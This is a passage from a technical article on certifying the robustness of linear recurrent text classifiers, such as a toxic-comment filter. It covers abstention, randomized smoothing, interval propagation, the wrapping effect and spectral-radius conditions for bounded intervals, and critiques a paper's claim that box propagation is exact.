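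*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. In the first test set, the 48 certified comments count towards it and the 20 misclassified ones do not. Any of the 32 abstentions might count, so robust accuracy is between 48% and 80%. Certified accuracy counts all 32 as failures, so it is a lower bound. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that attacks can instead overestimate robustness. If an attack changed the classifier's label on 10 of the 32, the upper limit would fall to 70%. These limits apply to the 100 comments tested. As an estimate for all comments from the same source, 48% has a sampling error of about 10 percentage points either way.

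If abstentions were left out of the count, the result would no longer be a lower bound. Here, 48 out of 100 would become 48 out of 53, or 91%. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports failed certifications as abstentions for this reason. In its attack tests, however, it makes the model always return a label, since an attack might otherwise fail merely because the model abstained.

Some abstentions are unavoidable. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out that every nontrivial model has some inputs arbitrarily close to a decision boundary, where even a tiny perturbation changes the label. The paper adds an extra label, ⊥, for inputs that the model cannot certify. A model that returned ⊥ for every input would meet the paper's definition of robustness but be useless, so meeting the definition is little evidence of a useful model unless its accuracy is also reported.

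### Abstention in other certification methods

Lin and Hong's verifier returns "Verified" or "Unknown". It first computes bounds for the whole perturbation set. If these don't verify the input, it divides the problem into cases, as in the example above. It returns "Unknown" when it runs out of useful divisions or reaches a preset limit on their number, so raising the limit can change "Unknown" to "Verified". Interval propagation through a linear classifier has no such limit, and repeating it gives the same interval.

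*Randomized smoothing*, the method behind the ImageNet figures above, abstains when it has too little statistical evidence to choose a label. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which returns the label that the original gives most often when random noise is added to the input. Nobody can compute the exact frequencies for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by classifying $n$ noisy copies of the input. Their procedure returns the most common label if its lead is large enough, and otherwise abstains. They set the required lead so that the probability of returning a label other than the smoothed classifier's is at most a chosen $\alpha$.

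With $\alpha = 0.001$ and votes split between only two labels, the leading label needs at least 67 votes from 100 copies to avoid abstention, or about 51.7% of the votes from 10,000. On ImageNet, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. These abstentions mean that the sample was too small to identify the smoothed classifier's label. They do not indicate whether a perturbation could change that label.

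A second procedure certifies robustness by using a small sample to guess the most common label and a larger one to find a lower confidence bound on that label's frequency. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the label and a radius within which the smoothed classifier's label stays the same. Otherwise, it abstains. More samples help only if the true frequency is above one half. The certificate can be wrong with probability up to $\alpha$, whereas a sound interval has no such chance of error.

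### What a filter can do when it abstains

The simplest option is to keep the label and record that it has no guarantee. This requires no extra computation or staff time, but the uncertified labels may also be less accurate. In the hypothetical test set, 32 of the 47 uncertified labels (68%) are correct, compared with 91% of the certified ones.

The filter can also defer to a person when it abstains. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost per input as the cost of the model plus the abstention rate times the cost of the fallback. At an abstention rate of 47% and ten seconds per review, a site with a million comments a day would need about 1,300 hours of review daily. Attackers can add to this load by altering comments so that the filter abstains.

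A filter can also block whatever it cannot certify as harmless. Even when the intervals are loose, it then blocks every toxic comment that the classifier recognises in its original form, provided an attacker perturbs the comment by at most $\delta$. The classifier gives the original comment a positive score, and the interval around the perturbed version contains that score, so the interval cannot lie wholly below 0 and the filter blocks the comment. However, this filter raises more false alarms. With a half-width of 0.2, it also blocks harmless comments with scores from −0.2 to 0, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.2.

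Finally, the filter can run a tighter method on the inputs where the first one abstained. Lin and Hong found that dividing the problem into cases increased the running time in every setting they tested, and in the worst case the number of cases doubles with each division. Zargarbashi and colleagues used a faster test first and ran full randomized smoothing only when that test failed. This cut the average number of network runs per image from 2,000 to 829, but the faster test may wrongly approve up to 5% of inputs on average. Interval propagation has no such error rate, so using it as the first stage would preserve the guarantee.

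The tighter method must be applied to the same classifier. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that passing uncertified inputs to a different classifier can produce false certificates, even if each classifier's certificates are sound. For example, suppose a first filter gives a comment the score −0.1 with half-width 0.2 and abstains, and a second filter certifies the comment as toxic. An allowed perturbation lowers the first filter's score to −0.25, which makes its interval [−0.45, −0.05]. The first filter therefore certifies the perturbed comment as harmless, and the second filter is never run on it. The combined system has certified two different labels for comments within $\delta$ of each other.

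## The exact output range, and where the propagated interval is wider

### The final score as a weighted sum

When the matrices are fixed, a simple formula gives the exact output range, so we can measure how much wider the propagated interval is and find out where the excess comes from.

Substituting the state equation into itself removes the intermediate states. After three steps,

$$x_3 = A x_2 + B u_3 = A(A x_1 + B u_2) + B u_3 = A^2 B u_1 + A B u_2 + B u_3.$$

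$B$ multiplies each input once, and $A$ then multiplies the result once for every later step. $C$ turns the sum into a score, and the last input also enters the score directly through $D$. If $g_k$ is the weight of the input $k$ steps before the end, then

$$s_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} g_k\,u_{T-k}, \qquad g_0 = CB + D, \qquad g_k = CA^kB \ \text{ for } k \ge 1.$$

Each $g_k$ is a row with one number per input coordinate, so a 64-word comment has 2,048 weights in Thapliyal's classifier. In the two-coordinate classifier worked by hand earlier, the weights are $g_0 = 0.5$, $g_1 = 0.1$ and $g_2 = -0.02$.

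### The exact range and the worst input

Since no input coordinate moves by more than $\delta$, a perturbation can change the score by at most

$$r^*_T = \delta \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} |g_k|\mathbf{1},$$

that is, $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. With $D = 0$ this is $\delta\sum_k |CA^kB|\mathbf{1}$.

An allowed perturbation reaches this limit. Adding $\delta$ to every input coordinate with a positive weight and subtracting $\delta$ from every one with a negative weight gives the highest score. The opposite perturbation gives the lowest. Scaling these perturbations down gives every score in between, so the exact output range is the whole interval $[s_T - r^*_T,\ s_T + r^*_T]$.

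In the worked example the inputs are 1, 1 and 1, and the unperturbed score is 0.58. At $\delta = 0.1$, the inputs 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 give the lowest score, 0.518, and the inputs 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 give the highest, 0.642. The exact range is therefore $[0.518, 0.642]$. The box calculation gave $[0.286, 0.874]$, which is 4.7 times as wide.

The exact output range has a half-width of $0.62\,\delta$ at every radius $\delta$, while the boxes give $2.94\,\delta$, which is about 4.7 times as wide. Dividing 0.58 by each coefficient gives the two limits mentioned earlier for this input, about 0.935 for the exact range and 0.197 for the boxes. At $\delta = 1$, the worst input sequence is 2, 0, 0, with a score of −0.04. The ratio between the half-widths depends only on the weights and the sequence length, so the exact certified radius is about 4.7 times the box radius for every correctly classified three-step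 input.

The exact range removes the need to abstain, because either the label is stable or the sign rule produces an allowed input that gets the wrong label.

A direct path from the input to the score can widen the gap further. Suppose the worked example had $D = -0.5$. The weight of the last input would be $CB + D = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so changing that input would have no effect. The box calculation bounds the two paths separately, adding $1.5\,\delta$ for the path through the state and $0.5\,\delta$ for the direct path. Its total half-width is $3.44\,\delta$, while the exact half-width is $0.12\,\delta$.

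### The same quantity in digital filters

Engineers have used this sum for decades to design digital filters, which turn one stream of numbers into another, for example to remove noise from a recording. Many of these filters are linear recurrences of the same form as the classifier. Their designers need to know how large the output can get so that the hardware has enough digits to store it.

A filter's *impulse response* is its output when the input is a single 1 followed by zeros. For a classifier with one number per input, it is the sequence $g_0, g_1, g_2, \dots$. *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (Balakrishnan and Boyd, 1992) studies the largest output a filter can produce when no input exceeds 1 in absolute value. This *worst-case peak gain* is the sum of the absolute values of the impulse response. The exact half-width of the classifier's final score is $\delta$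 times the sum of the first $T$ of those absolute values.

*The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008) proves the result with the same sign rule, in which the worst input follows the signs of the time-reversed impulse response. If the response is never negative, the worst input is constant, which is why the worst perturbation of "what a mess" lowers all three words. If the response changes sign, the worst input switches between its two extremes. Testing a filter with sine waves can therefore understate its peak gain. The peak gain can be up to $2n+1$ times the largest amplification of any sine wave, where $n$ is the number of poles (at most 8 for a filter with eight state coordinates).

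A filter may run indefinitely, so its peak gain is a sum of infinitely many terms. Stopping the sum early underestimates the gain, which would make a guarantee unsound. Balakrishnan and Boyd bound the missing tail from above and below, and their upper bound is at most $2n$ times the lower, where $n$ is the number of state coordinates. Volkova, Hilaire and Lauter (2015), in *Reliable evaluation of the Worst-Case Peak Gain matrix in multiple precision*, add an analysis of rounding errors. They calculate in advance how many terms they need, then use enough digits at each stage to keep the total error below a chosen limit.

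A classifier that reads $T$ words needs only $T$ terms and no tail bound, but the infinite sum covers inputs of every length. In the worked example, the first three terms total 0.62 and the infinite sum is about 0.731. An input of any length therefore keeps its label if its score is more than $0.731\,\delta$ from 0.

The filter formula needs one adjustment for the classifier. In both papers, an input reaches the state one step later than it does here, so $D$ has its own term and the gain is $|D| + \sum_k |CA^kB|$. In the classifier, the last input affects the score through both the state and $D$ at the same time, so $CB$ and $D$ must be added before taking the absolute value. The unadjusted formula is sound but loose. With $D = -0.5$, it gives 1.12 for the three-step example instead of 0.12.

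### Where the width comes from

The box calculation also amounts to a sum over past inputs. Unrolling the half-width recursion with $D = 0$ gives $r_T = \delta\sum_k |C||A|^k|B|\mathbf{1}$. It differs from the exact half-width only in taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so that terms of opposite sign can no longer cancel. Taking the absolute values in stages produces two further sums in between:

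$$\sum_k |CA^kB|\mathbf{1} \ \le\ \sum_k |C||A^kB|\mathbf{1} \ \le\ \sum_k |C||A^k||B|\mathbf{1} \ \le\ \sum_k |C||A|^k|B|\mathbf{1}.$$

Each inequality holds because the absolute value of a matrix product is at most the product of the absolute values, entry by entry. The sums for the worked example at $\delta = 1$ are as follows.

| Calculation | Sum | Last input | Second input | First input | Total |
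|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact output range | $\sum_k \lvert CA^kB\rvert\mathbf{1}$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| One box around the exact set of final states | $\sum_k \lvert C\rvert\lvert A^kB\rvert\mathbf{1}$ | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 2.50 |
| Also a box around each input's contribution to the state | $\sum_k \lvert C\rvert\lvert A^k\rvert\lvert B\rvert\mathbf{1}$ | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 2.88 |
| A new box at every step | $\sum_k \lvert C\rvert\lvert A\rvert^k\lvert B\rvert\mathbf{1}$ | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 2.94 |

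The largest increase, from 0.62 to 2.50, accounts for about four fifths of the excess and comes from computing the score over a box instead of the exact set of states. After the first step at $\delta = 0.1$, the reachable states lie on a line segment from $(0.9, 0.45)$ to $(1.1, 0.55)$, because a single number drives both coordinates. The coordinates rise and fall together, and the score subtracts the second from the first, so much of the change cancels. The smallest box around the segment also contains the corner $(1.1, 0.45)$, where the first coordinate is high and the second is low. No input produces that state, but its score of 0.65 becomes the upper end of the interval, while the highest score that can occur at that step is 0.55.

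If the readout added the two coordinates, with $C = (1, 1)$, they would not cancel in this way. With the same recurrence and state boxes, the exact total is 2.50 and the boxes still give 2.94, an excess of only 18%.

The share of the loss we attribute to the readout depends on the order in which we compare the steps. If a program puts a box around each input's contribution as it enters the state and calculates everything else exactly, the total is $\sum_k |CA^k||B|\mathbf{1}$, which in this example is also 2.50. Improving the readout alone would therefore recover little, because boxing each input's contribution has already lost the relation between the two coordinates.

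### The wrapping effect

The last increase in the table, from 2.88 to 2.94, comes from the wrapping effect. The effect is small here because there are only three steps, but it compounds with each new box.

When a square with sides parallel to the axes rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest axis-aligned box around it has sides $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times as long as the square's. The box also includes four corner regions outside the square. If the next step rotates the whole box by 45 degrees and encloses the result in another axis-aligned box, it enlarges those regions too. After eight such steps, the square has made a full turn and is back where it started, but the box is $(\sqrt{2})^8 = 16$ times as wide as the square.

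*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses this example, which goes back to Moore, and gives the factor for a rotation by an angle $\theta$ as $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$. A quarter turn has a factor of 1 because the square's sides are again parallel to the axes. When a full turn is divided into ever smaller steps, the total factor grows toward $e^{2\pi}$, or about 535.

In a classifier, $A$ can rotate the state in the same way while shrinking it. Xie and Alanwar give a matrix that rotates by 45 degrees and shortens every vector to 0.85 of its length. Its entrywise absolute value multiplies the sides of a square box by 1.2, so the boxes can grow without limit while the actual set of reachable states stays bounded.

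Wrapping can also be the only source of excess width. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) studies a filter in which each new value is 1.8 times the previous value, minus 0.9 times the one before that, plus an input term. The state consists of the two most recent values. The input enters through one coordinate and the output is one coordinate, so neither the readout nor the boxes around the inputs' contributions add excess width. The initial interval has a width of 0.1, and the input term has a width of 0.0141 at each step. After ten steps the interval has a width of 117, while the exact range has a width of about 0.24 if the input term can vary independently at each step. The interval grows so wide because the width calculation adds the 0.9 term, whereas the filter subtracts it and so largely offsets the 1.8 term.

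One way to reduce wrapping, which Revol tests, is to multiply by $A^k$ to jump $k$ steps at a time, so that we box the set only once every $k$ steps. Another, due to Lohner, turns the coordinate axes with the set so that the boxes fit more closely. It takes longer because the work per step grows with the cube of the number of state coordinates instead of the square. A fixed change of coordinates adds no work per step and can remove wrapping completely if it makes $A$ diagonal with real entries. None of these methods changes the classifier's scores. Zonotopes, or disks for states that rotate, can also follow the set more closely than boxes can.

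### When boxes follow the state without added loss

Xie and Alanwar give an exact condition for the wrapping effect to be absent. They call boxes *exact in time* if boxing at every step gives the same result as putting one box around the reachable set at the end. For a fixed matrix $A$ and the same radius at every step, this holds when

$$|A|^k\,|B|\mathbf{1} = |A^k|\,|B|\mathbf{1} \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } T-1.$$

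If $A$ has no negative entries, $|A| = A$ and the condition holds. The condition also holds if $A$ is diagonal, whatever the signs of its entries, because each state coordinate then evolves separately.

Some matrices that are neither diagonal nor free of negative entries satisfy the condition too. One of Xie and Alanwar's examples is

$$A = 0.4\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Reversing the sign of the second state coordinate turns every entry into 0.4 without changing the size of any box. The paper also proves a converse. If $A$ has no zero entries and the perturbation reaches every state coordinate, boxes can be exact in time for all lengths only if such sign reversals can make the entries of $A$ all positive or all negative. The matrix in the worked example fails this test because its off-diagonal entries, −0.2 and 0.1, have opposite signs, and reversing either coordinate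 flips both signs, so they remain opposite.

The condition covers only the step from 2.88 to 2.94 in the table. It assumes that each input's contribution is a box, which need not be true. With the matrix above, suppose an input adds the same amount to both state coordinates. The next step subtracts one coordinate from the other, so the contribution disappears. The box calculation treats the two amounts as independent and gives a half-width 0.8 times the original.

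Nor does the condition make the output interval exact. Consider a classifier with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = (1,\ -1), \qquad D = 0.$$

$A$ is diagonal, and each state box is as small as possible. The score after three steps has weights 0, 0.4 and 0.56, so its exact half-width is $0.96\,\delta$. The boxes give a half-width of $(2 + 1.4 + 1.06)\,\delta = 4.46\,\delta$, which is 4.6 times as wide. All the excess comes from the readout.

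Larger models have further sources of looseness. Xie and Alanwar tested two-layer models whose recurrences are diagonal with real entries, so boxes are exact in time. For small perturbations, interval bounds still implied margin losses 508 to 906 times the models' true sensitivity. These models also contain nonlinear operations, so the readout explains only part of the looseness.

### The claim that propagation is exact for every linear model

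Box propagation is not exact for every classifier with fixed linear equations, although Thapliyal states several times that it is and describes the result as the tightest possible interval for the output. The worked example is a counterexample. In a simpler one, a one-word comment has a single input number $u$, and $B$ copies $u$ into both state coordinates. If $C = (1, -1)$ and $D = 0$, the score is $u - u = 0$ for every input, but box propagation gives the interval $[-2\delta, 2\delta]$.

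The propagated interval can be wider than the exact output range. Each operation returns the smallest box for the box it receives, but that box leaves out the relations between its coordinates, and the next operation may depend on them. Thapliyal argues that the interval is exact because the model has no nonlinear activation functions, which force interval methods to approximate in ordinary neural networks. But Thapliyal also lists as a limitation that tighter bounds could certify more examples, which would be impossible if the interval were exact.

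Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove the general result for networks made only of linear layers. The exact half-width comes from multiplying all the weight matrices and then taking absolute values, whereas interval propagation takes the absolute value of each matrix before multiplying. For two layers, they show that the results agree for every input box only if, for each input and output, the contributions through different hidden values never have opposite signs.

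They also calculate how loose the bounds are before training, when the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0. With 500 hidden values between two linear layers, the expected exact half-width is about 5.6% of the expected interval half-width. A linear recurrent classifier that reads one word and has $D = 0$ is also a two-layer network, with the state as its hidden layer. Thapliyal's model has eight state coordinates, and for that number the formula gives a ratio of 43%.

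The same reasoning shows when Thapliyal's claim does hold. The weight of an input coordinate is a sum of products, one for each route by which the input reaches the score. A route enters at some state coordinate, moves between coordinates at each step and leaves through $C$. For the last input, $D$ counts as one more route. Box propagation gives the exact output range when, for each input coordinate at each step, the nonzero products have the same sign.

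The interval is exact if $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ have no negative entries, because every product is then nonnegative. It is also exact for any classifier with a single state coordinate and $D = 0$, because each input coordinate then has only one route. The model for "what a mess" meets both conditions, so its half-width of 0.175 at $\delta = 0.1$ is exact.

Thapliyal's trained classifier has no such restriction, since all four of its matrices can take any real values. $A$ starts as 0.9 times the identity matrix plus small random numbers. The boxes are exact in time at initialization only if the signs of the 56 off-diagonal entries form one of 128 patterns out of $2^{56}$, which has a chance of about 1 in 560 trillion. The wrapping effect is small at first because the off-diagonal entries are small, but training can enlarge them. The readout can lose precision from the start.

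The mistake undermines Thapliyal's conclusion that small margins, rather than loose bounds, limit the number of certificates, though it does not invalidate any certificate. Testing that conclusion would require the exact half-widths for the trained weights.

Digital filter specialists already knew that intervals could be loose for linear systems with feedback. Volkova and colleagues cite this looseness as a reason to use the exact peak gain.

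### Why anyone would still use boxes

For a fixed linear classifier with one radius, the exact sum is the better choice. A developer can compute it by repeatedly multiplying the row $C$ by $A$ to get the rows $C$, $CA$, $CA^2$ and so on, then multiplying each row by $B$ to get the weights. For Thapliyal's classifier, computing all 64 rows of weights takes about 20,400 multiplications, roughly as many as classifying one 64-word comment, and needs to be done only once. Adding up the absolute values of the weights then gives the exact half-width for every length from 1 to 64, and so an exact reach tube.

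Control engineers use the same idea for more general sets. The *support function* of a set gives the largest value of a chosen weighted sum of the coordinates over that set. For a sum of independent sets, the support functions add up. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* notes that evaluating the support function for a few weighted sums typically takes less computation than finding the whole reachable set, and that one weighted sum per linear safety limit is enough. A two-label classifier has one limit, a score of 0, so it needs only one weighted sum.

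Boxes have an advantage when the allowed change differs from word to word and the program must compute a bound after each one. The exact half-width after $t$ words is $\sum_k |g_k|\,d_{t-k}$, where $d_{t-k}$ lists the limits for the word $k$ steps back. When the next word arrives, the weight of every earlier word changes from $g_k$ to $g_{k+1}$, but not all by the same factor, so the program must keep the limits for all the earlier words and recompute the sum. For 64 words, the whole reach tube takes only about 67,000 multiplications. For an endless stream, the computation per word keeps growing unless the program drops the oldest words and adds a bound for them. The box update always uses only the current half-widths, which are eight numbers in Thapliyal's classifier.

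A state box also works with any readout. If a developer replaces $C$ or adds another score, one more multiplication gives bounds on the new score from the existing boxes. The exact method needs a new set of weights for each score, or for each difference between two scores.

The most important reason is that many models do not apply fixed weights to their inputs. In a selective model such as Mamba, the coefficients depend on the inputs, so the score contains products of inputs. If the score is $u_1u_2$, raising $u_1$ increases it when $u_2$ is positive and decreases it when $u_2$ is negative, so no single list of signs gives the worst perturbation. Interval arithmetic can still bound the product, and the soundness proof by induction still holds when the coefficients are also intervals.

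Training can also make the box bounds tighter. Mao and colleagues measured *tightness*, the exact half-width divided by the half-width from interval propagation, in small networks that sort colour photographs into ten categories. For nonlinear networks, they estimated tightness for very small perturbations. A network trained against attacks, without interval bounds, had a tightness of 0.001 and labelled 81.2% of unperturbed test images correctly. The same kind of network trained on its interval bounds had a tightness of 0.803 but labelled only 63.0% correctly.

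## How the interval grows with sequence length

Adding a word to the input never makes the box for the final state smaller. Unrolling the half-width recursion $w_t = |A|w_{t-1} + \delta|B|\mathbf{1}$ from $w_0 = 0$ gives

$$w_t = \delta\,(I + |A| + |A|^2 + \dots + |A|^{t-1})\,|B|\mathbf{1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and each further step adds a term without negative entries. If the terms shrink fast enough, the sum approaches a limit, and one number then covers comments of every length. Otherwise the half-width eventually exceeds any fixed margin.

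### The steady-state width

Suppose that the powers $|A|^t$ approach zero. Multiplying the sum by $I - |A|$ cancels everything except the ends:

$$(I - |A|)(I + |A| + \dots + |A|^{t-1}) = I - |A|^t.$$

The right-hand side approaches $I$, so the sum approaches the inverse of $I - |A|$. (The inverse exists, because $x = |A|x$ would imply $x = |A|^t x$ for every $t$, which forces $x = 0$.) The half-width therefore approaches

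$$w_\infty = (I - |A|)^{-1}\,\delta|B|\mathbf{1}.$$

The update leaves only this box size unchanged. An uncertain starting state would add the term $|A|^t w_0$, which decays to zero, so the limit does not depend on the starting box size.

In the two-coordinate classifier worked by hand earlier, $|A|$ multiplies the vector $(1, 0.5)$ by 0.6, so the sum is a geometric series and $w_\infty = (2.5\,\delta,\ 1.25\,\delta)$. The half-width of the score grows toward a limit of $3.75\,\delta$ and never exceeds it. It is $2.94\,\delta$ after three steps and within 1% of the limit after ten. At $\delta = 0.1$, the method certifies an input of any length if its score is on the correct side of 0 by more than 0.375.

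### A bound from two row sums

Thapliyal gives a simpler bound that needs no matrix inverse. Let $r_t$ be the largest entry of $w_t$. The row-sum norm $\|A\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute entries in any row of $A$, so no entry of $|A|w_{t-1}$ can exceed $\|A\|_\infty\, r_{t-1}$. In the same way, no entry of $|B|\mathbf{1}$ exceeds $\|B\|_\infty$. Hence

$$r_t \le \|A\|_\infty\, r_{t-1} + \delta\|B\|_\infty.$$

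Starting from $r_0 = 0$ and summing the geometric series gives, when $\|A\|_\infty < 1$,

$$r_t \le \delta\|B\|_\infty\,\frac{1 - \|A\|_\infty^t}{1 - \|A\|_\infty} \le \frac{\delta\|B\|_\infty}{1 - \|A\|_\infty}.$$

For the two-coordinate classifier, $\|A\|_\infty = 0.7$ and $\|B\|_\infty = 1$, so the bound is $3.33\,\delta$, while the largest half-width is at most $2.5\,\delta$. Thapliyal's corresponding bound for the score multiplies $r_T$ by the sum of the absolute entries of $C$ and gives $6.67\,\delta$ instead of $3.75\,\delta$. The bound is useful for reasoning about the model, but there is no benefit in using it in place of boxes that have already been computed.

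### Three conditions for a bounded width

Thapliyal writes that the interval stays bounded or not depending on the spectral radius of $A$, and then states the condition with the row-sum norm, as if the two were interchangeable. The *spectral radius* $\rho(A)$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$, which are the numbers $\lambda$, possibly complex, for which $Ax = \lambda x$ has a nonzero solution $x$. It determines how fast high powers of $A$ grow or shrink. There are three separate conditions:

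- If $\rho(A) < 1$, the exact output range stays bounded. The entries of $A^k$ shrink geometrically, so the sum of the absolute weights $|CA^kB|$ converges.
- If $\rho(|A|) < 1$, the box stays bounded, because the powers of $|A|$ approach zero.
- If $\|A\|_\infty < 1$, both stay bounded, and anyone can check this by adding up rows.

The three numbers always satisfy

$$\rho(A) \le \rho(|A|) \le \|A\|_\infty.$$

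To prove the right-hand inequality, take an eigenvalue $\mu$ of $|A|$ with $|\mu| = \rho(|A|)$ and a vector $v$ with $|A|v = \mu v$. Let $v_i$ be the entry of $v$ with the largest absolute value. Row $i$ of the equation gives

$$|\mu|\,|v_i| \le \sum_j |A_{ij}|\,|v_j| \le \|A\|_\infty\,|v_i|,$$

and dividing by $|v_i|$ gives the result. For the left-hand inequality, take $Ax = \lambda x$ with $|\lambda| = \rho(A)$. Taking absolute values gives $\rho(A)|x| \le |A||x|$, and repeated multiplication by $|A|$ gives $\rho(A)^k|x| \le |A|^k|x|$ for every $k$. If $\rho(|A|)$ were smaller than $\rho(A)$, the right-hand side would eventually fall below the left.

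In the two-coordinate classifier, the three numbers are 0.47, 0.6 and 0.7. For a diagonal matrix, all three equal the largest absolute entry, so the norm is the right number to test. This applies to Thapliyal's larger detector for harmful prompts, which has diagonal recurrences.

The condition $\rho(|A|) < 1$ is also necessary for bounded boxes if the perturbation reaches every state coordinate. Because $|A|$ has no negative entries, its spectral radius is an eigenvalue, a standard fact that Balakrishnan and Boyd also use. So some nonzero row vector $v$ with nonnegative entries satisfies $v|A| = \rho(|A|)\,v$. At every step, the weighted sum $v w_t$ is $\rho(|A|)$ times its previous value plus a fixed positive amount. It therefore grows linearly if $\rho(|A|) = 1$ and exponentially if $\rho(|A|) > 1$. Xie and Alanwar describe $\rho(|A|) < 1$ as the classical criterion for interval iteration.

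### A norm above 1 with a bounded box

Thapliyal's main proposition includes the stronger claim that if $\|A\|_\infty \ge 1$, the largest half-width grows at least as fast as $\|A\|_\infty^t$ and without bound. Thapliyal argues in the appendix that this follows because the geometric series diverges. But the series is only an upper bound on the half-width, so the half-width could stay bounded even though the series diverges.

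Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row sums to 1.1, so $\|A\|_\infty = 1.1$. The second half-width converges to $2\delta$, the solution of $w_2 = 0.5w_2 + \delta$. The first converges to $4.4\,\delta$, the solution of $w_1 = 0.5w_1 + 0.6 \times 2\delta + \delta$. After ten steps, the half-widths are about $4.37\,\delta$ and $2\delta$. The geometric series bound is $15.9\,\delta$ at that point and about $4{,}450\,\delta$ after 64 steps.

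Both eigenvalues of $A$ are 0.5, and $A$ has no negative entries, so $\rho(A) = \rho(|A|) = 0.5$. The norm overstates the growth because it uses the same half-width for both coordinates, although in the limit the second coordinate's half-width is less than half the first's.

The norm also depends on the units in which the model stores its state. If a developer stores half the first coordinate and doubles its coefficient in $C$, every score stays the same, but the entry 0.6 becomes 0.3 and the norm falls to 0.8. In *A Spectral Approach to Fixed Points in Product Spaces*, Ćwiszewski and Kryszewski (2026) prove a result for matrices without negative entries. Applied to $|A|$, it implies that some rescaling of the coordinates brings the norm below 1 exactly when $\rho(|A|) < 1$.

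Their proof constructs the units from the vector $q = (I - |A|)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, which satisfies $|A|q = q - \mathbf{1}$. Measuring coordinate $i$ in units of $q_i$ therefore makes the sum of row $i$ equal to $1 - 1/q_i$. In this example $q = (4.4, 2)$, and the row sums become 0.77 and 0.5. According to a lemma in *Solving piecewise linear equations in abs-normal form* (2017), a suitable rescaling makes the norm equal to $\rho(|A|)$ when every state coordinate affects every other, directly or through intermediate ones. Here the first coordinate never affects the second, so rescaling can bring the norm arbitrarily close to 0.5, but not equal to it.

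### A stable classifier with an exploding box

The opposite failure occurs with the 45-degree rotation that Xie and Alanwar use to illustrate wrapping:

$$A = 0.6\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\rho(A) = 0.6\sqrt{2} \approx 0.85$, and no perturbed state is ever further than about $4.67\,\delta$ from the unperturbed one. But every entry of $|A|$ is 0.6, so $\rho(|A|) = \|A\|_\infty = 1.2$. Both coordinates of the box have the same half-width, which is 1.2 times its previous value plus $0.5\,\delta$. After $t$ steps it is

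$$2.5\,\delta\,(1.2^t - 1).$$

The steady-state formula gives an impossible half-width of $-2.5\,\delta$ in each coordinate. A program that uses the formula therefore has to check that $I - |A|$ has an inverse with no negative entries, not just that the inverse exists. *Diagonal Stability of Discrete-time $k$-Positive linear Systems with Applications to Nonlinear Systems* (2021) lists this test among several equivalent ones.

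To illustrate the effect on certificates, let $C = (1, 0)$, $D = 0$ and $\delta = 0.2$. Suppose that a positive score is correct and that the unperturbed score is +1 at every length considered. The input weights, counting back from the last input, are 0.5, 0.6, 0.36 and 0. Four turns of 45 degrees make a half turn, so each further group of four weights is the previous group multiplied by −0.5184. Over an endless sequence, the absolute weights add up to $1.46/(1 - 0.5184) \approx 3.03$, so the exact half-width never exceeds $0.2 \times 3.03 \approx 0.61$.

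| Step | Half-width from the box | Exact half-width | Verdict from the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.29 | Certified |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.41 | Certified |
| 7 | 1.29 | 0.44 | Abstention |
| 8 | 1.65 | 0.44 | Abstention |
| 20 | 18.7 | 0.58 | Abstention |

The box certifies the input through step 6 and abstains from step 7 onward, although no allowed perturbation can change the label at any length. The exact sum certifies a score of 1 at every length for any radius up to about 0.33, even though the norm in this example is 1.2. Thapliyal argues, by contrast, that certification of long sequences becomes vacuous with any method when the norm is 1 or more.

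A smaller radius only postpones the problem. Xie and Alanwar derive the number of steps before the half-width reaches a given size, and this number grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. At $\delta = 0.02$ the box starts abstaining at step 17 instead of step 7, and each further tenfold reduction in $\delta$ delays abstention by only 12 or 13 more steps. For a 64-word input with the same score, the box certifies only radii below about 0.0000034.

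The same defect is worse in the digital filter that Revol studied, whose interval was 117 wide after ten steps. For this filter, $\rho(A)$ is about 0.949 and $\rho(|A|)$ is about 2.208. After 100 steps the interval is about $10^{33}$ wide, while simulated outputs settle near 14.

Sets that fit the state more closely fix the rotating example. Xie and Alanwar enclose the state in a disk, whose radius stays below $4.67\,\delta$. At $\delta = 0.2$ this bound is 0.93, which is small enough to certify the score of 1 at every length. Revol's remedy of boxing only once every $k$ steps works if $\rho(|A^k|) < 1$. Some such $k$ always exists when $\rho(A) < 1$, because $A^k$ then approaches zero. Here $k = 2$ is enough, because two steps make a quarter turn, which maps a box onto another box, and $\rho(|A^2|)$ is 0.72. The half-width of the score then approaches $3.03\,\delta$, which is also the limit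 of the exact half-width.

In Revol's tests on matrices of size 10 and 100 with $\rho(A) < 1 < \rho(|A|)$, methods that rotated the coordinate axes still diverged after about 30 to 50 steps. The $k$-step method converged and took little time, even including the search for $k$.

### Bounded widths, large widths and margins

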